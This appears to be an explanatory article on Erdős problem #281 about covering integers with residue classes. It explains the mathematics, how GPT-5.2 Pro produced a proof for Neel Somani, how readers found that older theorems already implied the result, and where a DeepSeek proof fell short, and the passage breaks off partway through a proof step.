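# Neel Somani, GPT-5.2 Pro and the Solution of Erdős Problem #281

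## What Erdős problem #281 asks

Erdős problem #281 is a question in number theory about covering the integers with repeating patterns such as "every third number" or "every tenth number, starting from 7". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his colleague Ronald Graham published it in 1980. In January 2026 Neel Somani gave the question to GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, which produced a correct proof that the answer is yes. Readers later noticed that two older theorems together already implied this result. Understanding the question takes little more than school arithmetic and attention to the order of the words "every" and "some".

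### Erdős's problems and Bloom's site

An "Erdős problem" is any question posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions in them and in his letters. He often offered a cash prize for a solution, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Not all of the problems are deep. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that some became central to whole subfields, while many others drew little attention and were solved with modest effort once someone tried.

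The mathematician Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use and put it online as erdosproblems.com, with a couple of hundred entries. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he added a comment thread to each problem in August 2025, and a community of professionals, students and amateurs formed around the threads. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems in the site's database on 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved.

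Bloom decides which problems to include. He wants the interesting ones, not all of them, and he usually requires that a problem make sense outside the technical paper where Erdős posed it. He sometimes rewrites Erdős's wording when it is obscure.

On the site, "open" means that Bloom knows of no solution. Specialists may never have tried the problem, and perhaps nobody has searched the literature thoroughly. Bloom warns visitors, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", and Quanta Magazine notes that some of these changes only recorded proofs that were already years old. The "open" label on #281 in January 2026 was therefore weak evidence that the problem was hard, and not much better evidence that it was unsolved.

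### Residue classes, density and the uncovered set

For a whole number n, called the modulus, the residue class a (mod n) consists of all integers that leave remainder a when divided by n. For example, the class 1 (mod 4) contains 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, as well as −3, −7, −11 and so on.

Natural density measures how large such a set is. It is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the integers from 1 to N that are in the set. A residue class with modulus n has density 1/n. Some sets have no density because this fraction doesn't converge. For example, the numbers whose first digit is 1 make up exactly one ninth of the integers up to 9, 99 or 999, but more than half of those up to 19, 199 or 1,999. Such a set still has an upper density, the largest value the fraction keeps coming arbitrarily close to as N grows (here 5/9), and a lower density, the smallest such value (here 1/9). A set has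 density 0 exactly when its upper density is 0.

Now take several moduli and choose one residue class for each. The uncovered set consists of the integers that lie in none of the chosen classes. If there are finitely many classes, the whole pattern repeats with a period equal to the least common multiple of the moduli, so the uncovered set always has a density and one can find it by counting within a single period. Filaseta, Ford and colleagues (2007), in *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences*, open with an example whose moduli are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The pattern repeats every 12 integers, and the classes whittle them down like this:

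| Class added | Remainders mod 12 still uncovered | Uncovered density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mod 2) | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1/2 |
| 0 (mod 3) | 1, 5, 7, 11 | 1/3 |
| 1 (mod 4) | 7, 11 | 1/6 |
| 1 (mod 6) | 11 | 1/12 |
| 11 (mod 12) | none | 0 |

The five classes cover every integer. If the moduli stay the same but every remainder is set to 0, the last three classes add nothing, because every multiple of 4, 6 or 12 is even and so already covered. The uncovered density is then 1/3. How much stays uncovered therefore depends on the remainders as well as the moduli, and #281 is about what happens when the remainders can be anything.

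### The statement

The question comes from Erdős and Graham's (1980) survey of open problems, *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory*. It concerns an infinite list of moduli n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … such that, however one chooses the classes aᵢ (mod nᵢ), the integers outside all of them have density 0. The question is whether, for every ε > 0, there must be a single k, independent of the choice of classes, such that the integers outside the first k classes have density less than ε.

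Let a = (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) be a complete choice of remainders, and let δₖ(a) be the density of the integers that lie in none of the first k classes.

- Hypothesis: for every a, the set of integers outside all the classes aᵢ (mod nᵢ) has density 0.
- Question: for every ε > 0, is there a k such that δₖ(a) < ε for every a?

In #281, one must name k knowing only the moduli and ε. An opponent then picks the remainders, trying to leave as much as possible uncovered, and the same k must bring the uncovered density below ε for every list the opponent could pick. If the opponent had to show the complete list first, k could depend on that list. Mathematicians call a bound uniform when one k works for all choices, as #281 requires.

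Having a k for each list does not guarantee that a single k works for every list. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, yet no whole number is larger than all the others. If the opponent had only finitely many lists, one could find a k for each and take the largest. But an infinite sequence of moduli allows infinitely many lists, and their values of k need not have a largest one.

The converse of #281 is easy. Suppose that for every ε a single k works for all choices of classes. The integers left uncovered by the entire infinite list of classes are also left uncovered by the first k, so their upper density is below ε. This holds for every ε, so the upper density is 0, which is the hypothesis of #281.

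Besides the order of "every" and "some", there is another obstacle to getting the uniform k from the hypothesis. An infinite list of classes can cover every positive integer even though each finite part of the list covers rather little. One example is the list 1 (mod 4), 2 (mod 16), 3 (mod 64), 4 (mod 256), and so on. Every positive integer i is covered, because it lies in the class for 4ⁱ. Yet the first k classes together cover a share of at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. The uncovered density therefore never falls below 2/3, so no k works for ε = 0.5 with this choice of remainders.

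These moduli are not a counterexample to #281 because they don't satisfy its hypothesis. If every remainder is 0, all the integers that are not multiples of 4 stay uncovered. The example does show why a proof must use the fact that the uncovered set has density 0 for every choice of remainders, and can't rely on one choice alone.

### When the moduli share no factors

If every pair of moduli is coprime, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides both, the opponent's choice of classes does not affect how much is left. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each combination of remainders occurs exactly once per period. A class modulo 3 therefore removes exactly one third of what a class modulo 2 has left, whichever classes they are. For example, two different choices of classes modulo 2 and 3 each leave a third of the integers. Removing 1 (mod 2) and 2 (mod 3) leaves the remainders 0 and 4 modulo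 6, and removing 0 (mod 2) and 0 (mod 3) leaves 1 and 5.

So for pairwise coprime moduli the uncovered density after k steps is the same for every choice:

δₖ(a) = (1 − 1/n₁)(1 − 1/n₂)⋯(1 − 1/nₖ).

With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the period is 210 and 1 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 remainders are left, a density of 48/210 = 8/35. As the primes are added one at a time, the density falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 4/15 (about 0.267) and 8/35 (about 0.229), so the smallest k that works for ε = 0.25 is 4. The density then falls slowly, and getting it below 0.1 takes the first 55 primes, up to 257.

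For pairwise coprime moduli, whether the product tends to 0 depends on the sum of the reciprocals 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + …. Since 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ, the product of the first k factors is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first k reciprocals. If the sum is infinite, the product tends to 0, and because the product does not depend on the remainders, the same k works for every choice of remainders. Euler proved that the reciprocals of the primes have an infinite sum, so the sequence of all primes satisfies both the hypothesis and the conclusion of #281.

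### Why an infinite sum is not enough in general

The same test does not work for all moduli, because it fails for the even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, and so on. Their reciprocals add up to half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. But if every remainder is 0, each class contains only even numbers, so the odd numbers, which have density 1/2, stay uncovered however many moduli one uses.

A better choice of remainders covers many more integers with the same moduli. The class 0 (mod 2) removes the even numbers, 1 (mod 4) removes half of the odd numbers, 3 (mod 8) removes half of what is left, 7 (mod 16) removes half of what remains after that, and so on, so the uncovered density tends to 0. Filaseta and colleagues give a short argument that, for any finite list of moduli, some choice of remainders leaves an uncovered density no larger than the product formula gives. The n classes of a modulus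 n divide the current uncovered set, so at least one of them contains 1/n or more of it. Choosing that class multiplies the uncovered density by at most 1 − 1/n, and doing this for each modulus in turn gives the result. They also found that a typical random choice leaves a density close to the product.

If the reciprocals of the moduli have an infinite sum, a good or typical choice of congruence classes will together cover almost all integers. Problem #281 depends on the worst choice, where moduli that share factors can reduce coverage because their classes overlap on the same integers.

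The infinite sum is still necessary. Suppose that all the moduli are larger than 1 and that their reciprocals have a finite sum. Set every remainder to 0. Choose m so that the reciprocals of all moduli after nₘ add up to less than 1/2. Let L be the least common multiple of n₁, …, nₘ, and consider the integers in the class 1 (mod L). None of them is a multiple of any of n₁, …, nₘ, because each leaves remainder 1 when divided by these moduli. A later modulus that shares a factor larger than 1 with L has no multiples in the class either, because every integer in the class leaves remainder 1 when divided by that factor. If a later modulus n is coprime to L, its multiples make up a share 1/n of the class. All the later moduli together therefore cover less than half of the class. Rounding errors in the counts don't affect this, since moduli whose reciprocals have a finite sum are sparse. A positive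 share of the integers stays uncovered, so the hypothesis of #281 fails.

The hypothesis therefore implies that the sum of the moduli's reciprocals is infinite, and for coprime moduli the two conditions are equivalent. When moduli share factors, the hypothesis is stricter, and no formula as simple as the product gives the uncovered density. Problem #281 is nontrivial only in this case.

### Covering congruences

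Erdős came to such questions in 1934, when the mathematician Romanoff wrote to ask him whether every large odd number is the sum of a power of 2 and a prime. Erdős and van der Corput separately showed that this is false, and Erdős found an entire arithmetic progression of odd numbers, none of which is such a sum.

Erdős's method was to cover the exponents k with congruence classes. If x leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, then x − 2ᵏ is a multiple of 3 for every even k, because 2ᵏ also leaves remainder 1. The same argument works for other classes of exponents with other primes. Once finitely many classes cover every k, the Chinese remainder theorem gives values of x for which x − 2ᵏ is always divisible by one of a few fixed primes. An extra condition on x removes the few cases where x − 2ᵏ could still be prime. In *On Some Problems in Number Theory*, Erdős called covering congruences "perhaps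 the most interesting new problem I raised (so far)".

A covering system is a finite set of residue classes that covers every integer. Mathematicians usually want its moduli to be distinct. In 1950 Erdős asked whether the smallest modulus in a system with distinct moduli can be as large as one likes. Bob Hough proved in 2015 that it cannot, because it is always below 10¹⁶, and Balister and four co-authors later lowered the bound to 616,000 (Balister 2019, *On Erdős Covering Systems*). In the known examples, the smallest modulus was never more than 42.

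In the 1980 survey Erdős and Graham also asked how much stays uncovered when a covering is impossible. They conjectured that if the moduli are distinct and lie between N and KN, for a fixed K and a very large N, then any choice of remainders leaves at least some fixed positive density uncovered. Filaseta and colleagues proved this in 2007, and showed that the uncovered density is at least any chosen number below 1/K once N is large enough. Another of Erdős and Graham's questions, which forms part of problem #204 on Bloom's site, was whether the divisors of some number n, excluding 1, can be the moduli of a covering system in which two classes overlap only if their moduli are coprime. Adenwalla (2026) proved in *A Question of Erdős and Graham on Covering Systems* that no such n exists.

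#281 belongs to this family but faces the other way. The minimum modulus problem and the conjecture about moduli between N and KN both concern the remainders that cover the most, and the difficulty is to show that even these fall short. In #281 the remainders that cover the least are the ones that matter, and the moduli run on forever. In mid-January 2026 its page on Bloom's site noted the easy converse, the infinite sum of reciprocals and the coprime case, and still had no solution.

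## How Somani obtained the proof from GPT-5.2 Pro

Neel Somani is a programmer who used to be a quantitative researcher at the hedge fund Citadel. Hüseynzadə (2026), in *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem*, identifies him as the founder of Eclipse, a platform for scaling the Ethereum blockchain. A week before he tried #281, he had settled another Erdős problem with the same model.

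### The model and its users

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The Pro version, available to paying users through ChatGPT, reasons at length before answering, sometimes for most of an hour. One postdoctoral mathematician who commented on the #281 result found it much stronger than anything they had used before, mainly because it usually reported failure instead of producing a proof with a hidden gap. This is one user's impression, but it may help explain why amateurs were getting usable proofs.

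Somani needed no special access, and others were also trying to solve Erdős problems with AI. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of the problems in December. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to #728, a question about divisibility. They told Quanta Magazine that the model made little headway if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem look easier than it was. Price would then paste the answer into a new conversation, ask the model to check it, and repeat this until he had an answer that looked workable.

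Even so, it took several people to turn the output into a result. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT write up the proof. According to the acknowledgements in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Barreto produced the original proofs, and Boris Alexeev simplified the argument with Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A forum user called KoishiChan searched the literature. Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested further ideas and found more literature. Tao and KoishiChan both later appeared in the thread for #281.

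Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from company laboratories with stronger internal ones.

### Problem #397

Somani's first success came on the weekend of 10 and 11 January. According to *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* (Harvey, 2026), Somani prompted GPT-5.2 Pro with Erdős problem #397, which is about central binomial coefficients. The nth central binomial coefficient, B(n), is the number of ways to choose n objects out of 2n, so the sequence starts 2, 6, 20, 70, 252. The problem is to determine whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of some of these numbers equals a product of others, with no number used twice.

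The answer is no. Delante's *GPT-5.2 Solves Erdős Problems* (2026) reports that the model ran for about 15 minutes and returned an infinite family of counterexamples. One family of this kind takes any whole number a from 2 upwards, sets c = 8a² + 8a + 1, and gives

B(a) · B(2a + 2) · B(c) = B(a + 1) · B(2a) · B(c + 1).

For a = 2 this makes c = 49, and the claim is that B(2) · B(6) · B(49) = B(3) · B(4) · B(50). The small factors multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the left and 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the right, a ratio of 3.96. B(50)/B(49) is 198/50, which is also 3.96, so the two sides are equal.

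The general case needs only the rule B(n + 1)/B(n) = 4 − 2/(n + 1). Isolating the two large factors on one side of the equation gives B(c + 1)/B(c) = 4 − 1/(2a + 1)². By the rule, this holds exactly when c + 1 = 2(2a + 1)², which is how c was defined.

Aristotle then turned the model's proof into Lean and Tao accepted it, Harvey reports. Bloom's site changed the problem's status to "DISPROVED (LEAN)".

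A non-specialist can easily test a result like this, because a wrong formula would almost certainly fail at the first value of *a* that anyone tried. A positive answer to #281 must hold for every possible choice of remainders, so checking examples cannot confirm it. For #281, Somani therefore depended much more on other people reading the proof.

### Choosing #281

Somani thinks mathematics is a good test for language models because "you can't bluff your way through a proof," as he says in an article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC.

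It is less clear why he picked #281 out of the roughly 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Several features would make it an attractive candidate. Its statement is a few lines long and needs no context from the paper it comes from, it asks a yes-or-no question, and little had happened to it since 1980. On the public wiki where he tracks AI results on Erdős problems, Tao offers the rule of thumb that a problem that appears only once in the literature, with little recorded follow-up, may well belong to the "long tail" of neglected problems, many of which are easy enough for current AI tools. The same features also make it more likely that nobody has looked hard for an existing solution.

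### One prompt and 41 minutes

The ChatGPT conversation is public through a shared link. Readers who opened it reported a single prompt and, after 41 minutes of reasoning, a single answer. One said that Somani seemed to have copied the problem in word for word. If these readers are right, he gave no hints about method, didn't correct a first draft, and did none of the repeated checking that Price used.

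It is unclear from their reports whether the model searched the web during those 41 minutes. If it did, it may not have found the older solution, since Tao later wrote that one of the two theorems behind that solution did not seem to be available online. The model's proof also takes a different route. But a search could still have turned up useful techniques.

Another reader gave the same prompt to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, which answered much faster and with a much shorter proof. The first half of that proof is sound:

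1. Suppose that for some ε no single k works. Then for every k there is some choice of remainders that leaves a density of at least ε uncovered after k classes.
2. Each modulus has only finitely many remainders. Some first remainder therefore occurs in bad choices for infinitely many k. Among those choices some second remainder occurs infinitely often, and so on.
3. Put together, these remainders form one infinite list a with δₖ(a) ≥ ε for every k.

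DeepSeek's text then assumes without proof that the integers outside all the classes also have density at least ε, which would contradict the hypothesis of #281. This step fails for the list 1 (mod 4), 2 (mod 16), 3 (mod 64), … described earlier, which covers every positive integer although its finite parts cover little. Getting from the finite stages to the whole infinite list is the real difficulty in #281, and DeepSeek's proof skips it.

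The reader who ran this test then had Anthropic's Claude Opus compare the two proofs, and it wrongly classified them as equivalent. Other people in the discussion found the gap by building a counterexample. A flawed proof can therefore pass as correct until someone competent reads it, and asking a second model to check the first is a weak safeguard.

The same prompt led one model to a correct proof and another to a false one, so its wording can't have supplied the missing idea. The comparison includes only one run of each model, so it doesn't show how often either would succeed. The shared conversation doesn't show this either, because it records one successful run and not how many other problems or attempts came before it.

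### What Somani posted

Somani posted the proof in the comment thread for #281 on Bloom's site. He asked readers to verify it, gave a short summary, and flagged a step where he suspected a gap.

Somani was considerate in how he posted the proof. Bloom complains that people without much mathematical background now post 100-to-200-page papers that an AI has written and checked and no human has read. Price says he can't verify the solutions he gets and relies on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who can. Somani's post, by contrast, was short enough to read in one sitting, and he pointed experts to a doubtful step to check first. He may have spotted that step himself or with a model's help, but he presented the proof as unverified.

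Somani chose the problem, pasted it in, published the answer and flagged the weak point. If readers described the conversation accurately, the mathematical ideas came from the model. Hüseynzadə quotes the entry on Bloom's site as crediting the proof as "Provided by Somani using ChatGPT". Somani wrote on X that he had solved the problem using only GPT-5.2 Pro, and some readers objected to his describing himself as the one who solved it.

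### From 16 to 19 January

The whole episode fits into a long weekend. Times are in UTC.

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 or 17 | Somani gives #281 to GPT-5.2 Pro |
| By the early hours of 18 | Somani has posted the proof, and Tao has read it and listed it on his wiki as an AI solution with no known predecessor |
| 18, 01:17 | Somani announces the result on X |
| 18 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicizes it on X |
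| 18 or 19 | KoishiChan finds that two older theorems already imply the answer, and Tao moves the entry to the wiki's section for problems with an earlier human solution |
| 19 | Tao publishes a blog post about the more obscure of the two theorems |

The start time is the least certain part. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* says that Somani submitted the problem to the model on 17 January. It is not a careful source, since it also says the problem had been in Bloom's database for 45 years, when he only started the database in 2023. The link to the shared conversation suggests a slightly earlier time, 23:06 on 16 January, based on what appears to be a time stamp at the start of its identifier.

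The time of the announcement is more certain, because the number X assigns to each post encodes when it was posted. Somani posted at 01:17 on 18 January, which was still the evening of the 17th in the United States. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* cites this post as its source for Tao's phrase "perhaps the most unambiguous instance", so Tao must have read the proof and commented on it before then. If the time stamp in the link is also right, little more than a day passed between the conversation with the model and the announcement.

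Somani's post also said that no prior solutions had been found. That was accurate when he wrote it, though the search had been short. KoishiChan's discovery therefore came after the post, but no later than 19 January, the date the feed aggregator TagTeam gives for Tao's article "Rogers' theorem on sieving", which describes the discovery.

News coverage was slower to update. At 17:00 on 19 January, Hüseynzadə still reported that mathematicians had confirmed a new solution to an open problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, however, acknowledged that earlier proofs might have influenced the model's answer, and included Tao's judgement that the new proof was "rather different" from them.

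## Checking the proof by hand

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof uses the profinite integers, a larger set than the ordinary integers in which limits behave well, to get from finite lists of residue classes to infinite ones. DeepSeek's proof skipped this step. The argument then has to return to the ordinary integers, because the hypothesis of #281 is only about them. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* lists the main ingredients as Haar measure, a pointwise ergodic theorem and a compactness argument. These are standard in graduate analysis, and a reader who accepts them can check the rest line by line.

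### How sparse classes add up

The congruence classes i (mod 4ⁱ), which begin 1 (mod 4), 2 (mod 16), 3 (mod 64), together cover every positive integer, although no finite number of them covers more than a third. Of the numbers up to 1,000, the first four classes contain 333. Each of the other 667 lies in a class that contains no other number up to 1,000. The number 6, for example, belongs to 6 (mod 4,096), whose next member is 4,102.

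Each of these later classes has a tiny density, but the i-th class still covers the number i, its smallest positive member. Up to any limit N, a few early classes cover about a third of the numbers, and many sparse classes cover the rest, one number each.

If finitely many sets don't overlap, the natural density of their union is the sum of their densities, but this rule can fail for infinitely many sets. Each single integer has density 0, but the set of all integers has density 1. So the density of what is left at the end need not equal the limit of the densities along the way. A measure, in the technical sense, does obey the addition rule for infinite sequences of sets. The proof therefore needs a measure that agrees with density whenever there are only finitely many classes.

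No such measure exists on the ordinary integers. Each integer would need measure 0, since it lies in a residue class of density 1/n for every n, and the addition rule would then give the whole set measure 0. This is why the proof has to add new points.

### Remainders for every modulus at once

An ordinary integer has a remainder for every modulus, and these remainders are consistent with each other. For example, a number that leaves remainder 7 when divided by 12 must leave 3 when divided by 4 and 1 when divided by 3. A profinite integer is any consistent choice of one remainder for every modulus, whether or not an ordinary integer has those remainders. The online mathematics reference nLab also calls the profinite integers the "profinite completion of the integers".

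The table compares two ordinary integers with a profinite integer s that is not one of them.

| | mod 4 | mod 16 | mod 64 | mod 256 | mod 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 3 | 15 | 63 | 255 | 1,023 |
| s | 2 | 6 | 22 | 86 | 342 |

The remainder of s modulo 4ⁱ is (4ⁱ + 2)/3. These remainders are consistent, since 342 leaves 86 on division by 256, 86 leaves 22 on division by 64, and so on. To complete the definition, let s have remainder 0 for every odd modulus. The Chinese remainder theorem then determines its remainder for all the other moduli. For example, its remainder modulo 12 is 6, the only remainder that is 2 modulo 4 and 0 modulo 3.

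The remainders of a positive integer stop changing once the modulus is larger than the integer. The remainders of a negative integer eventually stay a fixed distance below the modulus. The remainders of s do neither, so s is a new point.

Profinite integers form a group under addition, where one adds the remainders for each modulus separately. Two profinite integers are close if they have the same remainders for all moduli from 1 up to some large number. With this definition of closeness, the group is compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the group. One can find such a subsequence by choosing a remainder modulo 2 that occurs infinitely often in the sequence, then a remainder modulo 3 that occurs infinitely often among those points, and so on.

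Haar measure gives the size of a set. LMFDB's *Haar measure*, an entry in a reference database for number theory, explains that a compact group has exactly one Haar measure with total 1, and that shifting a set by an element of the group does not change its measure. On a finite group with g elements, each element has measure 1/g. In the profinite integers, the points with a given remainder modulo n have measure 1/n. Picking a random point according to Haar measure means picking a consistent set of remainders, one for every modulus, with all remainders modulo n equally likely.

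A single point has measure 0, because it belongs to a set of measure 1/n for every n. The ordinary integers form a sequence of such points, so together they also have measure 0. A set of profinite integers can therefore have large measure and contain no ordinary integers.

### The points outside every class

Let a = (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) be a fixed list of remainders for the moduli of #281. Let Cₖ be the set of profinite integers x that avoid the first k classes, meaning that x does not have remainder aᵢ modulo nᵢ for any i up to k. Whether x belongs to Cₖ depends only on its remainder modulo L, the least common multiple of n₁, …, nₖ. The profinite integers with a given remainder modulo L have measure 1/L, so the measure of Cₖ is the number of uncovered remainders divided by L, which is the uncovered density δₖ(a).

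For instance, the classes 0 (mod 2), 0 (mod 3) and 1 (mod 4) leave 2 of the 12 remainders modulo 12 uncovered, so C₃ has measure 1/6.

Each further class can only remove points, so C₁ contains C₂, C₂ contains C₃, and so on. Let C be the set of points that belong to all of them, the profinite integers that avoid every class on the infinite list. Because Haar measure obeys the addition rule for infinite sequences of sets, the measures of the Cₖ must decrease to the measure of C. In symbols, with μ for Haar measure:

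δₖ(a) = μ(Cₖ) → μ(C) as k grows.

This is the limit that fails for ordinary density. If C has measure 0, the uncovered densities for the list a tend to 0.

When the moduli are the primes and every remainder is 0, the only ordinary integers that avoid all the classes are 1 and −1. C contains infinitely many other points, such as the one with remainder 1 modulo every power of 2 and remainder −1 modulo every odd number. C still has measure 0, because the product (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5)⋯ tends to 0.

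For the list i (mod 4ⁱ), C has measure at least 2/3, or about 0.668 allowing for overlaps between the classes, but it contains no positive integer. So the positive measure of C does not by itself contradict the hypothesis of #281, which allows the ordinary integers that avoid the list a to have density 0. The proof needs another way to connect the size of C with the hypothesis.

### Back to the ordinary integers

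The connection comes from starting the count at a different point. Choose a profinite integer x and consider x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, and so on. For an ordinary integer m, the point x + m is in C exactly when, for every i,

x + m ≢ aᵢ (mod nᵢ), or in other words m ≢ aᵢ − x (mod nᵢ).

Although x may not be an ordinary integer, it has an ordinary remainder modulo nᵢ, so aᵢ − x does too. The integers m for which x + m is in C are therefore those left uncovered by another list of residue classes, with the same moduli and the remainders aᵢ − x. The hypothesis of #281 applies to every choice of remainders, including this one.

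For the list i (mod 4ⁱ), shifting by the point s in the table gives the remainders 1 − 2, 2 − 6, 3 − 22, 4 − 86, and so on. The new classes are

3 (mod 4), 12 (mod 16), 45 (mod 64), 174 (mod 256), 687 (mod 1,024), ….

These classes cover only 331 of the first 1,000 positive integers, whereas the original classes covered all of them. The smallest positive member of the i-th new class is more than two thirds of 4ⁱ, so a sparse class no longer contributes a number near the start. Up to N, the i-th class has at most N/4ⁱ + 1/3 members, and none if 4ⁱ is more than 1.5N. The N/4ⁱ terms add up to less than N/3, and the extra thirds add only on the order of log N, a negligible share of N, so at least two thirds of the positive integers stay uncovered in the limit.

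A shift by an ordinary integer can't achieve this. After a shift by t, the i-th class is i − t (mod 4ⁱ), which contains i − t itself. Every positive integer m equals i − t for some i, except perhaps finitely many if t is negative, so the classes still cover everything except a set of density 0. An ordinary integer can give the same classes as s for any finite number of moduli, but not for all of them. For example, 342 has the same remainders as s for the first five moduli and so gives the same first five classes, but from i = 343 onward the classes again contain 1, 2, 3, and so on.

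In this example one can write down a suitable shift. For an arbitrary list of moduli, the proof has to show that such a shift exists, and GPT-5.2 Pro used Birkhoff's ergodic theorem to do this.

Ergodic theory studies what happens when you apply the same measure-preserving map over and over. The map here is x → x + 1, which preserves Haar measure because it is a shift. Shapiro (2018), in *The Birkhoff & Maximal Ergodic Theorems*, motivates Birkhoff's theorem by starting from the weaker Poincaré recurrence theorem. By that theorem, almost every point in a set of positive measure returns to the set infinitely often. For #281, we also need to know how often the returns happen, because an infinite set can have density 0, as the square numbers do.

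Birkhoff's theorem, as Buczolich states it in *Divergent square averages and related topics*, is that the average of an integrable function along the first N steps converges for almost every starting point, meaning all except a set of measure 0. For the function that equals 1 on C and 0 elsewhere, the average over the first N steps from x is the share of the numbers m from 1 to N for which x + m is in C, so its limit is a natural density.

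If the map is ergodic, meaning that every set it leaves unchanged has measure 0 or 1, the limit equals μ(C) for almost every x. Adding 1 is ergodic on the profinite integers, but the proof of #281 doesn't need this fact. The averages all lie between 0 and 1 and each has mean μ(C) over the whole group, so their limit also has mean μ(C). If μ(C) is positive, the limit must be positive for some x.

For that x, the residue classes aᵢ − x (mod nᵢ) leave a set of positive density uncovered, which contradicts the hypothesis. So C has measure 0, and the uncovered density δₖ(a) tends to 0. Since the list a was arbitrary, this holds for every choice of remainders.

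The argument reaches a conclusion about a by applying the hypothesis to a different list, the one with remainders aᵢ − x.

### One k for every list

For each list a and each ε > 0 there is now a k with δₖ(a) < ε, but #281 requires the same k for all lists.

Dini's theorem closes this gap. If continuous functions on a compact space decrease at each point to a continuous limit, they converge uniformly, so a single k brings all the values within ε of the limit. This can fail without compactness. The interval [0, 1) is not compact because it lacks the endpoint 1. The powers x, x², x³, … decrease to 0 at each point of this interval, but no single power stays below 1/2 on all of it, because x can always be taken closer to 1.

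In #281 the points of the space are the lists of remainders, and the functions are δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …. Each modulus has only finitely many remainders, so the space is compact by the same selection argument as for the profinite integers. Each δₖ is continuous because it depends only on the first k remainders. Adding a class never increases the uncovered density, so the functions decrease, and the Birkhoff step showed that they decrease to 0 everywhere. By Dini's theorem, for every ε > 0 there is a k such that δₖ(a) < ε for every list a, which is the statement to be proved in #281.

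The proof gives no formula for k. In principle, one could find k by computing the largest uncovered density over all n₁ × n₂ × ⋯ × nₖ choices of the first k remainders, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and stopping when it is below ε. The theorem guarantees that this search ends but doesn't bound how long it takes. The older proof is more informative because it identifies the remainders that leave the most uncovered.

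### What DeepSeek's proof left out

DeepSeek's proof has the same last step. Its selection argument, which produces one list a with δₖ(a) ≥ ε for every k, proves Dini's theorem directly for this case. To get a contradiction, we also need δₖ(a) to tend to 0, which the profinite integers and Birkhoff's theorem establish.

DeepSeek's text replaces all this with a one-sentence argument that the intersection of the sets left uncovered at the finite stages has a density equal to the limit of their densities, because those sets are periodic and each contains the next. The list i (mod 4ⁱ) is a counterexample to that inference.

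The example shows a gap in the proof even though the moduli 4, 16, 64, … don't satisfy the hypothesis of #281. DeepSeek's text gave no reason for the sentence except that the sets are periodic and decreasing, which they also are in the example. Under the hypothesis, the sentence is true because both densities are 0, but that is the theorem itself.

The reader who exposed the gap used different sets: the integers whose remainder modulo 6ⁿ is at least 2ⁿ, for every n from 1 to k. The n-th condition excludes a share of 2ⁿ/6ⁿ = 1/3ⁿ. Together the conditions exclude less than 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so more than half of the integers remain, however large k is. Yet no positive integer m satisfies the condition for every n, because once 2ⁿ is larger than m, the remainder of m modulo 6ⁿ is m itself, which is less than 2ⁿ. This refutes the inference, although it removes many residue classes for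 each modulus and #281 allows only one. The list i (mod 4ⁱ) meets that restriction.

DeepSeek's proof could be repaired by shifting the list a, once found, to the list with remainders aᵢ − x for a suitable profinite x. The contradiction would then follow. Claude Opus wrongly called the two proofs equivalent, perhaps because they share a compactness argument. A reader with no background in ergodic theory wrote in the same discussion that DeepSeek's proof was fairly easy to follow and GPT-5.2 Pro's was not. Most of the unfamiliar material in GPT-5.2 Pro's longer proof belongs to the step that DeepSeek's proof lacks.

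### Averages in place of Birkhoff's theorem

Birkhoff's theorem is stronger than the proof needs. It shows that the density exists for almost every starting point, but a contradiction only requires one starting point for which the upper density is positive. A simpler averaging argument gives such a point.

For a profinite integer x, let F_N(x) be the share of the numbers m from 1 to N for which x + m is in C. For each fixed m, the points x with x + m in C form a shifted copy of C, so they have Haar measure μ(C). F_N is the average of the indicator functions of these N sets, so its mean over all x is μ(C) for every N.

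If the mean value of F_N is μ(C) for every N, then there is some x for which F_N(x) is at least μ(C) for infinitely many N, or at least keeps coming close to it. This holds because F_N is a share and so can't exceed 1. Without a bound that holds for every N, it can fail. For example, let G_N be the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals N between 0 and 1/N and 0 elsewhere. Its mean value is always 1, but at any fixed point other than 0 it is 0 from some N onward.

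The theorem that makes this precise is the reverse Fatou lemma. For functions with a common upper bound such as 1, it gives

mean of (lim sup F_N) ≥ lim sup of (mean of F_N) = μ(C),

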